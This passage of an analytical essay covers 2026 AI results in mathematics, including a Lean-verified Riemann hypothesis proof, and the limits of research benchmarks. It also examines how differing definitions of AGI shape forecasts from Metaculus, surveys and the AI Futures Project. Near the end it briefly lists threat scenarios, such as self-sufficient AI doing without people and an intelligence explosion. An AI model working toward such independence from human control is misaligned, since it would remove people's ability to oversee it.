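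*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge on who did what. By his account, he combined two ideas from a simpler setting and guided the work to the right analogue of it. Claude then proposed how long the chain should be, a step Alpöge singled out as astonishing. He also said that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The timeline begins with a result OpenAI published on 6 October, so the work of a rival company's AI also contributed.

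Other people had already made sure that the Riemann hypothesis was stated correctly in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The statement was in Lean's library, Mathlib. According to *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026), an early version depended on an arbitrary value that Lean assigns to the zeta function at a point where it is undefined. If that value had been zero, the statement would have been false for a trivial reason. Mathematicians showed that the value was about −0.98, and the current statement excludes the point.

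The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis was 17 million lines long, but checking it took about a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the statement was correct, that the code compiled and proved that exact statement, and that several independent checkers accepted the proof. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, found that the main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms.

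The proof clearly solves a stated problem, but it is harder to judge whether it also contains a new method. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, recalls the mathematician Terence Tao saying in March that people prized such problems because they expected a solution to require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas.

Zador writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that mathematicians have so far found no new type of mathematics in the proof. He used Claude to sort the proof's steps into a list of 35 fields and found steps in 12 of them. About 29% of the links between steps connected different fields, the highest share among the five proofs he compared. This fits Tao's second possibility. But Zador is not a mathematician, and he sorted the steps automatically from file names and the names of results. A proof with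 a lot of unnecessary material will also tend to span more fields.

The proof contained plenty of unnecessary material. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge let it grow partly because he found big numbers funny. Five days after the release, others had cut the code to 112,827 lines, about 1/150 of its original length.

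Even so, the long chain of theta lifts is probably a new method. The argument also proves a more general hypothesis about a family of related functions, so it applies to more than one case. Its importance will depend on whether anyone can use it elsewhere, and mathematicians are still trying to identify the central idea. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation but leaves one essential arithmetic bound unproved.

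### How much the person mattered

Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had asked Claude to try to resolve the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but it improved a related lower bound, offered to write up the result and recommended that a human number theorist check it. By November the hypothesis had been resolved. Alpöge's guidance, a better model or the mathematics that OpenAI had published in the meantime may explain the later success.

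Fukui's experience suggests that expert guidance helps. He is a forensic psychiatrist who thought he had proved that no 3 × 3 magic square consists of nine different square numbers. After a reviewer advised him to check the argument in Lean, he spent months doing so with AI coding agents. The agents completed large parts of the check, but the general case depended on a claim that his manuscript had never proved. He had relied on a polynomial not being a perfect square, but such a polynomial can still take square values. For example, t² + 1 is not the square of a polynomial, but when t is 0 it equals 1, which is a square number.

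The comparison with Alpöge is loose because the problems were different, the agents may have been weaker, and Fukui's conjecture might be false. A better experiment would give the same model the same problem in separate runs with expert supervisors, non-expert supervisors, and no supervisor. A definition based on discovery needs this information because a system that can make discoveries and a system that helps an expert make them are different candidates for AGI.

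### Three other results of 2026

The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, from 2009, would limit what quantum computers can do. Suppose a computer has to answer a yes-or-no question about a long string of random bits while reading as few of them as possible. The conjecture implies that, for most inputs, a quantum computer can't do this with exponentially fewer reads than an ordinary one. According to the conjecture, some single bit must have a noticeable influence on the answer. An ordinary computer can read that bit, then the most influential of the rest, and continue until the answer is nearly certain.

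The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026) reports that a research system built by the startup Physical Superintelligence found a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture on the third day of a run, using an unreleased Anthropic model. People had posed the question and built the system. Scott Aaronson, who made the conjecture with Ambainis, wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that experts had since gone through the proof and understood it.

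OpenAI's result concerns the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal such as a sound recording into its frequencies. The usual fast algorithm takes about n log n steps for n measurements. On 6 October OpenAI published AI-generated algorithms that take very slightly fewer steps, both for this task and for multiplying whole numbers (Aaronson, *The Mathocalypse*, 2026). In November it proved the minimum number of operations for circuits that only add numbers and multiply them by constants, which is about n√(log n) according to Maier's *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (2026).

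With a million measurements, log n is about 20, so the count falls from roughly 20 million to 4.5 million. Both figures leave out constant factors, which could make the new algorithm slower in practice. A faster algorithm is a new method almost by definition, even if engineers never use it.

The work on elliptic curves needed less originality. An elliptic curve is an equation such as y² = x³ + ax + b, and number theorists look for solutions that are whole numbers or fractions. A line through two known solutions usually leads to a third, and the curve's rank is, roughly, the number of independent solutions needed to generate all the others. Nobody knows whether ranks have a limit. Between August and November, AI-assisted searches raised the record rank from at least 29 to at least 32, according to Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026). The searches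 used a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006.

| Result | Stated problem solved? | New method? | New question or concept? | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | Yes | Probably | None known | The conjecture, its formal statement, earlier methods and Alpöge's guidance |
| Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture | Yes | Unclear | None known | The conjecture and the research system |
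| Fourier transform | Yes, for one kind of circuit | Yes | None known | The question and the way of counting steps |
| Elliptic-curve ranks | Record raised, main question open | No | None known | The search technique |

The fourth column is weak evidence that AI can't form concepts. Companies choose famous problems for their systems and announce the solutions, but a useful new concept could go unnoticed in one of those 17 million lines. Recognition can also take a long time. Galois died in 1832, and his work reached most mathematicians only in 1846, when Joseph Liouville published it.

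The evidence about posing questions is somewhat better. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* lists choosing important questions, rather than merely tractable ones, among the things people still do better. Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at Epoch AI, similarly found AI systems not very good at suggesting unsolved problems for one of the group's tests. Claude's improved lower bound is a small example to the contrary, since it came from a question nobody had asked Claude to answer.

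### What tests of research can measure

In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra 50 well-defined, unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. Astra got the right final answer on 49, at an average cost of under $3 per problem.

Because the solutions were unpublished, Astra couldn't have looked them up or memorised them. The result is good evidence that it can do calculations that physicists need in their research. But someone had already decided what to calculate, which quantities mattered and what form the answer should take. In research, these decisions can take much longer than the calculation. For example, a physicist may spend six months wondering why two measurements disagree before spending an afternoon on the integral that explains the difference.

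Grading against known answers also makes it hard to recognise a better one. Several of Astra's answers counted as wrong until the testers found that the mistakes were in the human solutions. Correcting an expert's unpublished calculation is a small discovery, but a purely automatic grader would have marked it as a failure.

Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, which has the same limits. Epoch AI's newer collection, *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, uses questions nobody has solved. Each contributor writes a program that can check a proposed solution, so the tester doesn't need to know the answer.

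This works for problems whose solutions are hard to find and easy to check. In 2019, for instance, Andrew Booker and Andrew Sutherland found three whole numbers whose cubes add up to 42. The search took more than a million hours of computing time, but anyone can check the result with a few multiplications. Solving such a problem adds to human knowledge, which no score on TheoPhysEval can do. But Burnham admits the constraints are "somewhat unnatural", because each problem has to be unsolved, interesting and checkable by a program. That leaves out most new theories and nearly all new concepts.

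### Solving and understanding

On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. Tao and the other signatories accepted that AI could now solve major problems, but argued that AI companies were harming mathematics by using famous problems as benchmarks. In their view, the goal of mathematics is understanding, and solving a problem is only a proxy for it.

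In the past, proving a famous conjecture was a good proxy for understanding the proof. The person who did so could normally explain the proof, say which parts were essential and apply the method to something else. Alpöge, however, released a complete proof before he had mastered much of the mathematics around it, so he could not yet teach the proof.

Fukui calls the gap between knowing that a theorem is true and knowing why an "understanding debt". He argues that someone has to work out why, because methods spread only when someone understands them. Zador makes a related point about science, noting that Newton's laws both predicted and explained the planets' paths. A proof too large for anyone to understand as a whole may be the mathematical counterpart of a prediction without an explanation.

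One answer to the medallists is that a proof can be useful before anyone understands it. Yates notes that mathematicians had proved hundreds of results of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then …", and all of these now hold without the "if". Understanding may also come later. Experts could follow the Aaronson–Ambainis proof within weeks, and three days after the Riemann proof was certified, other mathematicians proposed a joint project to write a version that people can read. This could still go badly if AI produces proofs faster than people can absorb them. In October, OpenAI released 706 results at once.

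The medallists were defending what mathematicians value, which is separate from whether a machine is intelligent. A system might understand its proof very well even if no person does. To test this, one could remove an assumption from the theorem and ask the system what still holds, or give it an unrelated problem where the same method works. If it could apply its methods to new problems by itself, either Fukui's claim about minds would be wrong or Claude would have to count as a mind.

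### From proofs to experiments

Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check the results. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, argued after the Riemann proof that the same methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test" (quoted by Mowshowitz). Williams raises the possibility that AI's ability doesn't extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming. Both could be right, because much of experimental science is hard to test definitively.

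One difference is that computers can check proofs much faster than labs can run experiments. One of Sutherland's checkers checked the entire Riemann proof in under 28 minutes, so a single computer could check about 19,000 proofs of that length in a year. A six-month experiment on mice could be run only twice in succession in that time.

Experiments also produce wrong results by chance. Suppose an AI proposes 1,000 hypotheses, of which 50 are true, and a laboratory tests them all. If each test detects 80% of true hypotheses and wrongly confirms 5% of false ones, the laboratory will confirm about 40 true hypotheses and 48 false ones. More than half of the apparent discoveries would be mistakes. Lean would have rejected every false proof, so a mathematician can let a system make thousands of bad attempts with little harm, while a biologist would have to repeat each promising experiment.

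Fukui draws a similar boundary. In medicine or psychology, he writes, a machine can rerun a data analysis, but it can't decide whether a measurement captured what it was supposed to. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* adds physical grounding and the unwritten skills of experimental work to the human advantages. It also notes that science is easier than many other activities in one way, since nature doesn't deliberately try to deceive the scientist, as a business rival might.

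The limited evidence from 2026 fits this picture. Astra did almost perfectly on calculations in theoretical physics. In Epoch AI's trial on its own research, where nobody had supplied a checker, models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and Astra mistook a fault in its own experiment for a finding. That experiment ran entirely on computers, so a lack of hands or laboratory skill can't explain the mistake. Astra needed to suspect that something was wrong with the data, which mathematicians working in Lean never have to do.

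Progress in experimental science will probably be uneven for this reason. Fields with fast and reliable checks, such as algorithm design, should benefit first, and nutrition and psychology much later. A funder could test Bennett's artificial scientist directly by giving an AI system and several experienced research teams the same laboratory budget for two years, letting each choose its own questions, and paying independent laboratories to repeat the main findings. The repeats would show which findings were true, but it could take another decade to learn which questions had been worth asking.

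## How the choice of definition changes forecasts

People who give a date for AGI are often predicting different events. In October 2026 the investor Nathan Benaich ended the predictions in his annual *State of AI Report* with "AGI 2027" but did not define AGI. He grades his predictions every year, and of the previous ten he counted two as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. When a prediction has several conditions he grades it on all of them, but Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that this one has none.

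That spring, a panel of experts expected AGI, strictly defined, in about 2050. A gap this large comes partly from disagreement about how fast AI will improve and partly from the definitions. The effect of the definitions is easiest to see when the same people give dates for more than one event.

### Two questions on Metaculus

Metaculus, a public forecasting site, has run two questions about AGI since 2020. Both ask when a single system will meet every criterion on a list.

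| | Weaker question | Stronger question |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | pass a Turing test by text, of the kind that would win the old Loebner Silver Prize | pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, against judges trying to expose it |
| Exams | 90% on Winograd problems, which ask what a pronoun refers to; 75th percentile in SAT mathematics | 90% on average in a large set of exam subjects, with at least 75% in each; 90% on interview-level programming problems |
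| Action | explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari from written instructions |
| Median forecast, October 2025 | August 2027 | October 2033 |
| Median forecast, second half of 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

The stronger question is Barnett's (2020) *When will the first general AI system be devised*. Leading models have largely saturated the old benchmarks it uses as exam and programming criteria, so the remaining criteria are a long Turing test and assembling a model car. Because the car task requires a robot, the 2030 date is partly a forecast about robotics, although most recent definitions of AGI leave out physical work.

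Between October 2025 and the second half of 2026, the forecast date for the stronger question moved almost three years earlier. The forecast date for the weaker question moved to June 2028 in the middle of the period, but ended only 19 days later than it began. Someone who followed only the weaker question would have concluded that AGI had come no closer in a year when models' scores on unfamiliar puzzle games rose from below 1% to nearly 100%.

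The forecast for the weaker question may have stalled because it depends on details that have little to do with how capable AI is. In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, thought the Atari game was the only criterion still unmet, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). But he credited the other three criteria to three different models, and the question requires one system to meet all four. It also allows fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data, a limit that any model trained on much of the internet has almost certainly exceeded. Forecasters therefore have to guess how strictly Metaculus will apply its rules, and whether anyone will test a system on the 1984 Atari game under the required conditions.

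The stronger question can also resolve without a demonstration. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a prediction market that copies it, also accepts a confident and credible statement by the developers that their system meets the criteria, or a majority vote by the question's author and two experts. Brockman's remark in September that AGI had arrived would not be enough, because he didn't claim that Astra could build the car.

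Forecasts can differ even when they use identical criteria. Manifold's small market has shown an expected date in 2036, about six years after the Metaculus forecast. Manifold reports an average over dates up to 2100, and a small chance of a very late date can pull an average far beyond the median.

### All tasks and all occupations

In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, using a design close to a controlled experiment on definitions. They asked one randomly chosen group when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked the other group the same about every occupation. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

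Taken literally, these answers are inconsistent. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, and the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. The instructions for both questions were to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. Random assignment also makes it unlikely that the second group was simply more pessimistic.

The word "occupation" may bring to mind a whole person with responsibilities, such as a surgeon or a judge, while "task" suggests something small and well defined. The second group had also just been asked to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, which probably made difficult cases easier to think of. The 69-year gap is therefore good evidence that wording affects forecasts, but weak evidence that the two events will happen decades apart.

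The dates weren't stable either. A year earlier, the same two questions had produced 2060 and 2164.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a later survey with a much more exact definition. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the institute asked its panel about a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile of 2025 on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
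- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

This specifies most of what OpenAI's charter leaves open, including which humans AI must outperform, on how much of the work, and at what price. But a footnote in the institute's summary instead describes the milestone as beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work.

The institute asked for the chance that more than half the panel would agree before 2100 that this system existed, and for the year in which that would happen, rather than asking directly when the system would arrive. The median expert gave an 80% chance and, assuming it happened, a median year of 2050. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, gave 2047.

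A headline of "AGI by 2050" would omit the 20% chance that the panel does not agree this century. Including it lowers the overall chance by 2050 from 50% to 40%. If the panel does agree this century, experts gave a 75% chance that it will do so by 2065. Assuming the probability rises evenly between 2050 and 2065, the overall chance passes 50% in about 2057. This is approximate because the median answers to separate questions may come from different people.

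In the same survey, the median expert expected a model to succeed on 80% of eight-hour software tasks by 2030, twenty years before their date for AGI. Superforecasters expected it by 2028. The panel evidently thought a system could do a day's programming fairly reliably many years before it could do everyone's office work.

### Automating AI research

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, mostly avoids the word AGI and predicts when AI will take over particular kinds of work. It uses three main milestones:

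- **Automated Coder.** The leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- **Superhuman AI Researcher.** An AI company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI.
- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI.** AI is better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks, and could automate all white-collar work.

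The coder and researcher milestones compare AI alone with people alone, so a company could reach them while people were still very useful. Suppose engineers without AI produce 100 units of software a month, AI without engineers produces 110, and the two together produce 300. The company would rather lose the engineers than the AI, which satisfies the definition, but losing the engineers would still cut its output from 300 units to 110.

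In April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress in the group, moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). The group's forecasts changed far more in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted that the Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI would arrive before 2028. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo had given even odds that the Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029.

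The main reason for the change was a report by METR, which had spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. METR used an index that combines many tests into one score. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models had been gaining about 15 points a year, and that from October 2025 the rate was about 29, or 1.9 times as fast. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current extra speed. The extra speed is 0.9 of the old rate, and 80% of that is about 0.7, so AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.7 times the old one. In Lifland and colleagues' own model, this had less than a 4% chance of happening by November, even with Kokotajlo's assumptions.

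They then used several methods to estimate when the Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive. Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement gave July or September 2027. Extending the share of Anthropic's research that AI does gave late 2027, and extending staff's self-reported productivity gave mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to cases that matched the 1.7 figure, gave February 2027. These estimates agree fairly well, but several rely on data from Anthropic, so an error in those data could affect them together.

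The group previously based its forecasts on METR's time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, explained that nobody knew what time horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite one would be enough. They now prefer to measure how much AI speeds up engineers. If engineers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, the gain is 0.5, and the group estimates how long the gain takes to double. After one doubling, engineers would work twice as fast as without AI, and after another, three times as fast. This measures something closer to the milestone, but it depends on engineers' estimates of their own speed, which were badly wrong in METR's trial of early 2025.

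Other forecasters accept the milestones but dispute the dates. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also lists six things people may mean by "timelines", including the arrival of a particular ability, a visible effect on the physical world, and the point after which human decisions no longer matter. A forecast can be right about one of these and wrong by years about another.

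### Different events and different beliefs

| Event | Who forecast it, and when | Central forecast |
|---|---|---|
| "Weakly general" AI | Metaculus, second half of 2026 | September 2027 |
| "General" AI, including the model car | Metaculus, second half of 2026 | November 2030 |
| 80% success on eight-hour software tasks | Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | 2030 |
| Panel agrees that AI outperforms strong professionals at office work | the same experts | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
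| Superhuman AI Researcher | AI Futures Project, November 2026 | probably 2027 |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | AI Futures Project, November 2026 | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Machines can do every task | AI researchers, 2023 | 2047 |
| Machines can do every occupation | AI researchers, 2023 | 2116 |

Differences in definition can't explain the whole spread in forecasts. Top-Expert-Dominating AI has to beat the best experts, while the system in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey only has to beat professionals at the 90th percentile. The harder milestone should come later, yet it is forecast to arrive about two decades earlier. The survey's extra conditions on price, commercial release and agreement among the panel might account for a few years. Most of the difference must come from the two groups' beliefs about the pace of progress, especially whether AI will speed up its own development.

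Recent evidence on the pace of AI progress favours the people with earlier dates. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasts, compared predictions with what had happened over 18 months. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most and AI experts somewhat less, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Similarly, experts in the institute's survey expected the longest 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 to be 3.4 hours, and METR measured 3.1 hours before the survey had closed. But being right about 18 months of test scores doesn't show that someone is right about when all office work will be automated.

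### A bet on ten tasks

At the end of 2024, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage bet on whether AI will be able to do at least eight of ten tasks, drawn from two of Marcus's essays, by the end of 2027. If it can, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. At these 10:1 odds, Brundage would need about a 91% chance of winning to break even on average.

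| Type | Tasks | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding stories | follow a new film and know when to laugh; answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text | plausible, but judges would have to choose the works and assess the answers |
| Reliable writing | write engaging short biographies without inventions; write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases | inventions are easy to check, persuasiveness and interest are not |
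| Learning | master the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours | met for ARC-AGI-3's simple games, unclear for fast three-dimensional ones |
| Exact technical work | write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description; turn any published proof into a form that a computer can check | proofs look met or nearly met, bug-free code does not |
| Exceptional work with little or no human help | write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre discoveries | depends almost entirely on the judges |

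The evidence is strongest for the proof task, because models produced computer-checkable proofs of several very hard results in 2026. A strict judge could still ask for a test on proofs sampled at random from the literature, since the task covers arbitrary proofs and not only the ones that companies chose to work on.

The code task is harder than it looks. The Claude C compiler is ten times the required length but had known bugs, and even a program that passes every test may contain bugs.

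Three of the ten tasks require prize-winning quality, and Brundage needs eight, so he loses unless AI can do at least one of those three. Discoveries are probably his best chance, but much is left to the judges. For the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, they would have to decide whether mathematics counts, since it has no Nobel Prize, and whether Levent Alpöge's guidance was more than "little or no human involvement".

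When Astra came out, before the autumn's proofs, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks (quoted in the forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*). Forrester objects in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI, and that Marcus switched to them after helping to write the ten-ability definition. The first objection is fair, since hardly any individual could do eight of the ten. The second is wrong, because the bet came almost a year before the definition.

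A bet with written criteria can be settled, which may not be true of a forecast that just says "AGI 2027". But Marcus could win his bet in a year when AI does most office work, only because no model has written a great novel.

### Whether the measures move together

The choice of definition would matter much less if all abilities improved together. Researchers can test whether they do by looking for a common factor in benchmark results. They make a table with a row for each model and a column for each test, then rescale the columns so that tests with more spread-out scores don't count more. Next, they find the weights that make the models' weighted totals differ as much as possible. If strong models tend to be strong at everything, that one total will predict most of the individual scores. Researchers can then repeat the search on whatever the total doesn't predict.

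In 2025, Greg Burnham of Epoch AI found a large general component in AI models' benchmark scores and a smaller one that he called "Claudiness", because Claude models scored high on it. Claude models were better at agentic tasks, and worse at vision and mathematics, than their general level would suggest.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, introduced the same year, uses a related method that can compare models even when they took different tests. It gives each model a capability C, and each test a difficulty D and a steepness a, and chooses the values that best fit the formula

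expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model scores 50% when its capability equals the test's difficulty. The formula also shows why correlated scores don't imply that models will pass different thresholds at the same time. For example, an easy test might have difficulty 0 and a hard one difficulty 6, with *a* = 1 for both.

| Model's capability | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.2% |
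| 3 | 95% | 5% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 50% |

A single number determines a model's scores on both tests, so any model that does better on one also does better on the other. But if one definition of AGI requires 50% on the easy test and another requires 50% on the hard test, models that meet the first definition must gain six points on that number to meet the second. That takes three years at two points a year and 18 months at four, so faster progress brings the dates for different definitions closer together.

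Factor analysis can also miss an ability completely. If every model scores zero on a test, the scores don't vary, so they can't correlate with anything. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on long-term memory storage under the ten-ability definition, so a common factor calculated from those two models would contain no information about that ability, however important it was for AGI.

Scores can also rise together because newer models are better at almost everything, as with ARC-AGI-3 and the year's mathematical proofs. Models released at about the same time can still differ a lot. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra got nearly the same score on the revised *Agents' Last Exam*, but Fable averaged 17 points higher on Epoch's own work.

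The choice of tests also matters. According to 凤凰网, most of the tests in METR's index have clear goals and checkable results, so the index may be a poor measure of how well AI handles the vague and unsupervised parts of a job.

METR's estimate that progress has nearly doubled in speed is also weak because it assumes that a point near the top of the index represents as much improvement as a point near the bottom, which depends on how the testers estimate each test's difficulty. When METR tried other reasonable assumptions, the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times. If it is 1.1, the pace of progress has hardly changed since October 2025, and there is much less reason to move the AI Futures Project's dates.

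### Whether to keep the term

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, thinks people should stop using the term AGI. She describes the concept as a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. The term was useful when AI was far from all of them, because it indicated a general direction. Progress since then has been uneven. AI now meets some definitions and falls well short of others, whereas it might have met them all at about the same time if its abilities had risen smoothly from the level of a mouse to that of a person. As a result, people who use the term imagine different things while believing that they agree.

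She suggests that anyone who expects AGI to change the world should name the change and what would cause it. She gives four examples:

- Fully automated AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly builds better AI.
- AI as adaptable as people could cause huge and permanent job losses.
- Self-sufficient AI would no longer need people to supply its energy and chips, and could do without them.
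- Conscious AI, or AI that deserved moral consideration for another reason, should change how people treat it.

These events could happen in almost any order. An AI research system might be useless at running a power station, and a conscious system might be bad at mathematics. Toner recommends the term "superintelligence" to people who only want to say that AI has a long way to go, because she thinks superintelligence is still far enough away for the term to be useful. One of her readers replied that the term's meaning was already starting to shift in the same way.

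The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving has compared progress towards AGI to approaching a region with vague borders. A driver from Paris can tell that the Alps are getting closer, and that it is time to think about snow chains, even though nobody can say exactly where the Alps begin. Similarly, a government can prepare for AGI without settling which model will be the first to qualify. The comparison therefore supports keeping the term "AGI".

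Toner could accept a loose definition of AGI while it is still far off. Her complaint is that the term stops being useful once some people say AGI has arrived and others say it is still some way off. At that point, people planning for what comes next need a more specific milestone.

There are two better reasons for keeping the term AGI. First, decades of forecasts use it. If everyone drops it just as AI starts to meet the easier definitions, it will be harder to hold people to their predictions. Second, the replacements need definitions too. "Fully automated AI research" could mean the Automated Coder, the Superhuman AI Researcher, or a laboratory with no people in it, and "as adaptable as people" raises all the questions about learning that AGI does.

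How much the choice of definition matters also depends on the pace of progress. Mowshowitz expects a Superhuman AI Researcher to lead quickly to AI that can do everything else. If he is right, several of Toner's milestones could arrive within months of one another, and the choice of definition would matter little for planning. If progress slows, AI could spend a decade meeting some definitions but not others, and Toner's advice would become more valuable every year.

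A vague word does more harm in a dated forecast than in casual use, because someone will eventually want to check whether the forecast came true. Benaich could have kept "AGI 2027" and added one sentence saying what would make him mark it wrong.
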